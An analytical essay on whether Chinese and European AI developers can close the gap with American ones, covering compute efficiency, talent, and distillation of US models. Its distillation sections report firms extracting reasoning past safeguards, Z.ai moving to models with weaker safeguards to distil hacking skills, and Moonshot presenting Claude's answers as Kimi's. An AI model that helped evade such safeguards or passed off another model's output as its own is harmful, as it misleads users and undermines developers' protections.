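effective gap = (leader's compute / follower's compute) × (leader's efficiency / follower's efficiency)

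If a new method doubles the efficiency of both the leader and the follower, a tenfold gap stays tenfold, but it falls to fivefold if only the follower has the method. The essay concludes that skill probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and most of the evidence supports that.

### What Chinese developers have invented

DeepSeek has greatly reduced the memory that long texts take up. To write each new token, a model refers back to the earlier ones, a process called attention. It stores numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's V2 model compressed the cache to take far less space, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. The V4 models also merge the entries of neighbouring tokens, and some of their layers read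 only the most relevant entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

The cache has since shrunk again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on DeepSeek's September model, gives the cache's size as 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the company's first model. The cache for a million tokens therefore takes up 0.9 gigabytes instead of about 390. Huawei's 950DT has 96 gigabytes of memory, so one chip could hold the cache for about a hundred million-token texts if it held nothing else, while the first model would have needed about four chips for one such text.

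Compressed attention may come closest to meeting Epoch AI's condition, because high-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Chinese chip production. But American developers also benefit from using less memory, and the savings are largest for very long texts, which matter more for serving users than for the main training run.

Sparse expert models, also called mixture-of-experts models, reduce the arithmetic needed for training as well. A conventional, dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one divides many of them into "experts" and sends each token to only a few. DeepSeek's version uses smaller experts and more of them, and keeps some always active for knowledge that every token needs. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, but splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of the resulting 64 allows more than 4 billion for the same amount of arithmetic.

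Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *DeepSeekMoE* that a sparse model with 16 billion parameters performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same data, while using about 40% of the computation. But most of that saving was already available to everyone through earlier sparse designs such as Google's GShard. In a test with small models, DeepSeek's version needed about a third less computation than GShard.

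The third advance, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), lowers the cost of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from its own good answers. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced the second model with a comparison between several answers to the same question:

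advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Suppose 16 of 64 answers to a mathematics problem are right, with right answers scoring 1 and wrong ones 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

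GRPO saves the memory and computation that the second model would take, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) recommends it for training large models with limited resources. But developers have to generate more answers, typically at least 64 per question for stable training, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Huawei's chips lag Nvidia's least when generating answers, so GRPO probably suits Chinese developers slightly better than American ones.

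DeepSeek's overall progress has been fast. In its own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash was about as good as that of V4-Pro, released five months earlier, with a third of the parameters. The standard approximation for training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives:

V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 calculations

V4.1-Flash: 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 calculations

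At that pace, DeepSeek could close a tenfold gap in about 14 months if American methods did not improve. But American methods are improving, and a single pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

### Why more compute helps with invention

Epoch AI doubts that followers will out-invent the leaders, partly because experiments need compute. But Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 methods found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow progress in methods dramatically. This is some evidence in favor of developers with few chips. However, among methods that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year, so a follower whose research compute grows more slowly will be able to test fewer of the most demanding ideas.

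The leaders also gain more from some methods, even when everyone has them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target, which takes a larger training run. A set of smaller improvements made since 2017 had about the same benefit at every scale they tested.

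A method like the transformer can therefore widen the gap. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and the method makes the leader five times as efficient but the follower only three times, the effective gap grows from 10 to almost 17. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. But their largest test models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models extrapolate far beyond what they tested. The benefits of the next important method may also scale differently with compute.

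Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much compute and skill each contribute to model performance. They separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the study period, but the compute used to train the best models grew about 5,000-fold.

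In these results, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, the lowest estimate for any of the ten major developers. Skill mattered much more in building small, cheap models below the frontier. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models such as R1, where DeepSeek did especially well. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Compute figures for many of the closed models are also outside estimates.

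### How long copying takes

Just knowing that something is possible helps a follower, because it can put its researchers on a problem it knows has a solution. DeepSeek took only 4.3 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks with its R1 model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

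AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was harder to copy. A small academic team released a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The team's training run took four weeks, so most of the seven months probably went into working out the method.

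A pure copier's lag also depends on how soon it learns that the leader has something new. The table assumes the leader releases its model four months after finishing it, roughly the delay Cloutier and colleagues assume for Anthropic's Mythos. The quick case uses the two weeks reported for Anthropic, and the slow case uses six months, as for AlphaFold 2. Both use Epoch AI's illustrative three months for training.

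| | Quick copier | Slow copier |
|---|---|---|
| Leader finishes its model but has not released it | 4 months | 4 months |
| Follower works out the method | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| Follower trains its own model | 3 months | 3 months |
| Lag behind the leader's release | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| Lag behind the leader's finished model | 7.5 months | 13 months |

Most measured lags for Chinese models fall between the two public figures, 3.5 and 9 months. Competent copying could therefore produce such lags even if Chinese developers invented nothing important. Copying can also be faster than the table shows when the new method works on a model the follower already has, as when DeepSeek built R1 on V3.

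Developers that copy methods still need to run experiments, as the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows. Published descriptions rarely include which settings failed or how to keep a large run stable. Even a follower that reproduces a method perfectly has less compute to use it with.

### Copying in the other direction

When a Chinese developer publishes a useful method, American developers can copy it faster than Chinese developers can copy a secret one. DeepSeek releases its models' weights with long technical reports, so American developers can skip most of the work of reconstructing its methods. They still have to test a method and train a model with it, which gives DeepSeek a temporary advantage.

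DeepSeek could release its models without technical reports, but anyone who runs an open-weight model needs to know its structure. The training process is easier to hide. A developer that wanted to keep a better design secret would have to stop releasing weights, as Alibaba has done with its best models.

Chinese and American developers draw on the same published research. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method that researchers elsewhere had published in 2024, and based part of V4.1-Flash's design on YOCO, another published model. Meta's Llama 4 uses sparse experts, as DeepSeek-V3 does, according to *LIMINAL* (2025). Sparse experts are older than both models, so this doesn't prove that Meta copied DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check how much the closed American models rely on Chinese methods, because the developers publish so little about those models.

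### Where researchers train and work

Hiring someone who already knows a method is faster than reconstructing it. If a researcher leaves the leading developer before a model's release, the new employer could in principle skip the first two delays in the table and begin training. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society on the "tacit knowledge" that moves with researchers, such as a sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

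Most leading Chinese AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019 have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 people who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, worked at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. But a few returnees can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot in 2023.

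Data on DeepSeek's staff cannot show what share of all Chinese researchers in America go home. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found in April 2025 that 24% of the contributors to the company's papers had ties to the United States, and that nearly 70% of these worked in China at the time. The study began with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so it naturally found many who had returned.

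The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update to the DeepSeek study covers 356 authors across seven papers, up to and including V4. More than half had never had an affiliation outside China. American visa rules and salaries have little direct influence on such a workforce, though some members might have gone abroad under other conditions.

China's share of leading researchers has grown quickly. In 2019, 29% of the NeurIPS authors in Sheehan and Zhuang's data had begun their studies in China, and by 2022 nearly half had. Over the same period, the share working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, and the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. In a sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference, about half the authors had earned their first degrees in China and 12% in the United States. Conference papers are an imperfect measure of frontier skill because the leading American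 companies keep much of their best work secret.

### Pay and hiring

Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and about $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high.

Closing that gap would cost a Chinese developer little compared with chips. Paying an extra $200,000 each to 356 people, the number who have written DeepSeek's main papers, would cost about $71 million a year, or 1% of the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June 2026. Senior researchers would cost far more, especially those with valuable shares in an American company, but a developer could still use new revenue to hire talent more easily than to buy advanced chips.

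Job advertisements suggest that Chinese developers mostly train their own talent. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected advertisements from six Chinese developers in June. The average minimum experience for technical jobs was 1.6 years, compared with 5.5 years at American developers. The Chinese average counts campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among the Chinese advertisements that gave a figure, the average was 3.4 years, which leaves a smaller gap with American developers.

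Campus recruitment accounted for nearly 20% of the open engineering jobs. The Chinese government urges universities to make it graduates' main route into work, and ByteDance has a programme called Top Seed for students and recent graduates. The people who lead the work can still be experienced when the minimum requirement for a job is low. Johnston and Zegart found that DeepSeek's 31 main contributors had more than 1,500 citations each on average.

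The Chinese jobs were also less geographically concentrated than the American ones. Of the Chinese advertisements, 63% listed Beijing, and most of the others were for Hangzhou or Shanghai. About 85% of American frontier developers' jobs were in San Francisco. Ideas probably spread faster when researchers live in the same city and often change employers, which helps the American developers copy one another. Still, several of the main Chinese developers are near one another in Beijing.

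The advertisements also show how scarce chips shape the work. ByteDance wanted engineers who could get more performance from Nvidia's chips, and for another role it gave priority to people with experience of Huawei's Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. A developer with enough Nvidia chips could mostly avoid the work of adapting software to several kinds of chip. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also hiring people to help build or run their own data centres.

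### Moves abroad and travel limits

Recruiters still compete for Chinese researchers on both sides of the Pacific. ByteDance had a booth at the December 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, where Chinese researchers were weighing whether to stay in America or go home, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Talent has also left China. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, relocated from China to Singapore and agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. The Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while they investigated the purchase, and demanded that Meta undo it.

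Beijing has since made it harder for other researchers to leave. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some founders, executives and researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any foreign trip (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). On 15 September China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives.

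These limits may keep experienced people in China, but they could hurt Chinese developers in the long run. A researcher in California considering a job at Moonshot now has to ask whether the Chinese government will let them leave again. Ambitious engineers in China have a reason to go abroad early, before they become important enough to need permission. Researchers who attend fewer foreign conferences would also hear less about what American developers are trying.

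### What a ban on foreign nationals would do

American developers depend heavily on people from other countries. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. Similarly, in Sheehan and Zhuang's 2019 data, only 31% of researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. The share who are still foreign nationals must be lower than the share who trained abroad.

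A lasting ban like the June 2026 order, which covered Anthropic's foreign employees, could do much more damage than the two-week interruption did. Suppose 40% of a developer's researchers are foreign nationals, and using its best model makes each researcher 20% more productive. If the foreign researchers lose the model but keep their jobs, the developer's total research output falls by about 7%:

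0.4 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 0.07

If these staff cannot work on the new models at all, the developer loses up to 40%. The loss could be larger where a team depends on one person's knowledge. The developer could apply for licences for its staff, but every new model might then require another round of approvals.

Some of the excluded researchers would probably leave for developers in China, Europe or elsewhere and take what they know with them.

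## Training data and distillation from US models

A developer that cannot hire the people who built a leading model can still query the model and train on its answers. US security agencies now describe this practice, called distillation, as the core of how Chinese developers build their models. But a developer that distills also needs the same kinds of data as every other frontier developer: web text, licensed and expert-written material, practice environments, and records of real use. Chinese developers have plenty of web text but fewer useful records of professional work.

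### Which data are scarce

A model gets most of its general knowledge from web text. DeepSeek and even Meituan, a newcomer, have each gathered more than 30 trillion tokens for a single model. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that Chinese developers have "plenty of data" but lack compute. Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has a reason to stress compute, but the token counts support its claim about data.

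Expert-written material includes worked solutions to hard problems and sample answers in fields such as law. Developers need money rather than chips to obtain it, so new revenue would help them get it more directly than it would help them get compute. Developers seldom publish what they spend on this material, and the evidence of a shortage is indirect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude for work that experts might otherwise do. Z.ai used it to write tasks, supply solutions and score training data, and the phone maker Xiaomi used it to judge answers. Expert work is presumably expensive for Chinese developers, as it is for American developers, who can use their own models to reduce the expense.

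Developers use practice environments for reinforcement learning. A typical one is a copy of a software project with a known fault and tests that pass once the model fixes it. Alibaba used Claude to help build its environments, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programmers' working set-ups from records of their sessions. Neither case proves a shortage, but a strong model can do much of the work of building environments, which gives an advantage to whoever has the strongest model.

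American developers' clearest lead in training data is probably in records of real use. When a programmer gives a coding agent a job, the developer can see what the programmer wanted, what the model did, and whether the programmer accepted the result or gave up. If the customer's terms allow it, the developer can turn the session into a training example or a new practice environment. More customers provide more examples, including unusual ones, though once a developer has thousands of requests for similar web pages, another adds very little.

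Chinese developers have huge numbers of users but often collect the wrong kind of data for training, or none. Doubao is a consumer chatbot, and Wu and colleagues report that about 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products such as its companion app. Z.ai earned most of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, so it may never see how customers use them. Chinese models can process more text in a week on OpenRouter than DeepSeek used to train V4.1-Flash, but the records go to whoever runs the model, which for open-weight models is often another company.

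Xiaomi seems to have collected users' sessions through a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, which it offered to programmers and then extended. As the trial was ending, Xiaomi began putting the saved sessions through Claude to produce training data, and Anthropic suspects that this was the trial's purpose. A customer who leaves an American developer can therefore help a Chinese one without paying it, a benefit that the diversion share does not include.

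### How distillation works and why it is cheap

A distiller chooses questions that exercise the skill it wants and saves the answers of a stronger model, the teacher, along with the teacher's written reasoning if it can. It filters out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number, then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers token by token.

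*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Learning by trial and error wastes far more effort when the questions are hard. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts and tries each question 64 times, a typical number for GRPO. It will find a right answer to fewer than one question in 150. On the rest, every attempt gets the same score, so the model learns nothing. A teacher model that can solve the problem immediately provides a complete worked solution, and the student learns from every token instead of from a single score at the end.

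The amounts of data are small too. Epoch AI puts the data needed to distil DeepSeek R1 at around 4 billion tokens. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass over that much text takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 calculations

That is about 5,000 times less than the estimate for all of R1's training. The comparison overstates the savings from distillation, because Alibaba had already done the expensive first stage of training the student, an existing Qwen model. A developer using distillation still has to pay for that stage or start from an open-weight model that has already been through it.

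### What it is worth

DeepSeek measured the effect by distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. R1 is a sparse model with many more total parameters than any of them. The table gives the distilled models' scores on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (easier mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
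| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student lost only 4.5 points on MATH but more than 20 on each of the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute for their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores. A likely reason is that a student can learn how to work through problems from a few billion tokens of examples, while GPQA also tests scientific knowledge that those examples rarely contain. OpenAI distils its small "mini" models from its larger ones, and they are similarly weak at recalling facts.

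Limited evidence from broader sets of tests suggests several-fold savings from distillation. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its training method. GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, and human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

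Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. If distillation made a follower three times as efficient, the gap would shrink to 3.3-fold. In the parity formula, m would rise from 1 to 3. If a tenth of lost revenue reached Chinese developers, the loss needed for equal budgets would then fall from $92 billion to $73 billion. Distillation favours followers in a way that most published methods do not, because the leader has no better model to learn from.

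Weaknesses that remain in the student model limit the benefit of distillation. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model generally needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires chips.

### The allegations

American developers had complained about distillation since early 2025, but they made detailed accusations a year later. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees were systematically collecting its models' outputs, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Anthropic published much larger numbers on 10 September.

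| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
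| MiniMax | Over 13 million | | |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times February's total, though better detection may account for some of the rise. DeepSeek's daily rate was higher than its place in the table suggests, at about 860,000 exchanges compared with roughly 250,000 for Moonshot.

Not every exchange with Claude was a training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research. Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the answers for training. Those customers' opinions of Kimi were therefore based partly on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with high confidence, but the evidence is mostly in its own logs,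 which outsiders cannot examine.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory of 8 September, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

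Some of the advisory's claims do not fit the models' release dates. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Some of the data may have gone into later versions. The agencies also state that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3, because the June export order interrupted its release. Fable data could have improved the last stages of K3's training but is very unlikely to have improved the main run. In its report, published two days after the advisory, Anthropic said that Moonshot sent the overwhelming majority of its requests to the older Opus models.

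The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Including that data would not change the figure much, since 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000 at an assumed $25 per million. The figure leaves out experiments and failed runs too, which cost much more.

China's government denies the charge and defends distillation. In July, its Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to depend on copying them, and that they already lead the world in some areas, such as designing web pages. The ministry's answer to the September advisory, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calls distillation a neutral technique that American companies also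 use on Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese developers. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that the reply does not answer the allegations against each company.

The ministry's point about timing is a fair objection to the Fable 5 claim, but Moonshot had been able to query older Claude models for months. Separately from Anthropic and the US government, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found that distilling American models had become mainstream industrial practice. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to NDTV. There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models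 on a large scale, but not that distillation is the core of their work, given how much they spend on experiments and how much DeepSeek has invented.

### Can a distiller take the lead?

People who dismiss distillation as a route to parity argue that a copy cannot be better than the original. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. MiniMax is an example of that dependence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

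But a student can beat its teacher at tasks with checkable answers. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, five of them contain at least one right answer 99% of the time:

1 − 0.4^5 ≈ 0.99

The developer keeps only the right answers, so the student trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. The developer can also use several teachers with different strengths, as the US agencies believe Chinese developers do.

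Chinese developers also use American models for purposes other than imitation. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Judging an answer is often easier than producing it, so a model that learns from its own attempts with a good grader can in principle become better than the grader. Distillation also makes those attempts more useful for training. If it raises the success rate on a type of problem from one in 10,000 to one in ten, nearly every group of 64 attempts will include a success to learn from.

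Kimi K3 may already outperform its teacher on some tests. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Opus models. Surpassing an older Opus model is still much easier than surpassing the frontier. K3 was still behind Fable 5, and Moonshot would need research that distillation can't provide to surpass a model like that across the board. Distillation could leave it with more compute for such research.

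### Hiding the reasoning or withholding the model

A teacher model's reasoning is more valuable to a distiller than its final answers because it shows the student model how to reach them. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic has added software that blocks attempts to extract the original. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that the company's new measures had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

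Even a 99% cut in the data a developer collects might leave enough for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 each. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 1.2 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 12 billion, three times the amount needed to distil R1. The remaining tokens may be less useful, and newer models may take more data to distil, but a large percentage reduction does not by itself mean that distillation has stopped working.

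Distillers can also switch to another model when one is well protected. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Z.ai turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai's employees considered weaker. The US government later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. One developer's defences therefore achieve little unless its American competitors have similar ones.

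Blocking distillers costs little revenue. Anthropic has acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of requests, but at $25 per million tokens, even 10 trillion tokens would bring in $250 million, or 0.3% of its October run rate. Anthropic puts false alarms at less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, so the blocking should affect few honest customers.

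According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the US agencies also recommend secretly sending suspected distillers to weaker models or altering their answers. A distiller that does not know its data are bad may train on them. This measure is riskier than the others because an honest customer caught by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why, and foreign customers already have doubts about relying on American models.

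Withholding the best models is the surest defence against distillation and by far the most expensive. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. If keeping its best model from the public cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue, it would lose $16 billion a year at October's run rate. If ending distillation lowered m from 3 back to 1, US developers could lose $19 billion more before budgets were level, so the benefit would barely exceed the loss. There would be no benefit if OpenAI or Google kept selling an equally good model, because distillers would use that one.

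A US developer could keep its strongest model private and sell a smaller model distilled from it, which most customers may find nearly as good. Foreign developers that distill the smaller model would then start further behind. This would cost the US developer less than banning all foreign customers. Such a ban would add little protection, because Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

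In May, Anthropic predicted that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in chip controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That forecast combines both policies, so it does not show how much distillation alone contributes to the present lag. Models that Chinese developers train from late 2026 onwards will provide better evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, but Moonshot could have collected most of its data before Anthropic introduced its defences in October. If distillation matters as much as the US agencies believe, and other American developers adopt similar defences, the lag should grow in 2027 even if China's chip supply does not fall.

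## Developers in Europe and other countries

Paris-based Mistral can buy the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers have to rent abroad, smuggle in or do without, but it lacks money, and its best model scores below several of theirs. The US government also generally lets most other developers outside the United States and China buy American chips, but they have far fewer customers and investors than the leading American developers.

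### Mistral's money and chips

According to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, Mistral's revenue run rate was above $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, and the company aimed to reach $1 billion by the end of the year. Meeting that target would require 2.5-fold growth in about ten months, whereas Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in the ten months to the end of October. At those rates, Mistral would fall further behind Anthropic even if it met its target.

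Samsung Electronics led a €3 billion investment (about $3.5 billion) in Mistral in September, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls it the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, and at that rate the round would pay for about seven weeks.

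Mistral's first large data centre is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. The company borrowed $830 million for it in March and planned to install 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and supply 44 megawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*. A GB300 nominally does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so the planned chips are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, or 3% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

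Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said the September round would give the company compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. The March loan came to about $60,000 per chip. At that rate, the entire September round would buy 58,000 chips, or about 145,000 H100e. Six Chinese developers had an average of about 143,000 H100e each at the end of 2025. Mensch's claim is therefore plausible if he meant a start-up such as Moonshot, but not if he meant ByteDance. Mistral also has to pay for research and expansion from the round, and Chinese developers will add compute while it builds.

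Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, but Bruyères-le-Châtel and a 23-megawatt site in Sweden provide only a third of that. It has secured another 96 megawatts at Fouju, also near Paris, with an option to expand the site to 200, but La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) says the site will open in early 2028. IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026) describes a plan for a 1.4-gigawatt French campus with Nvidia and the Emirati fund MGX before 2030. Meanwhile, Mistral gets more research out of its few chips by serving customers on them during the day and training models at night.

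### How good Large 4 is

Mistral released a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October and the weights later that month. The model has a trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months on about 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips, as Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports. The exact number was 3,800. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 25% utilisation, the run took about:

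3,800 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 calculations per second × 0.25 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 calculations

That is slightly more than DeepSeek's V4-Pro took and almost three times as much as its V4.1-Flash.

The scores in the table are from Artificial Analysis. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports the score for GPT-6 Astra, and Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports the others.

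| Model | Country | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 | |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 46 | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 44 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 39 | $0.27 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | France | 38 | $1.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | United States | 38 | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | China | 36 | $0.67 |

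Large 4 is the highest-scoring model on this index from outside the United States and China. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored a point higher with about a third of the training compute, so DeepSeek seems to use compute more efficiently. Even if the compute estimate for Large 4 were twice the true figure, DeepSeek's model would still have used less.

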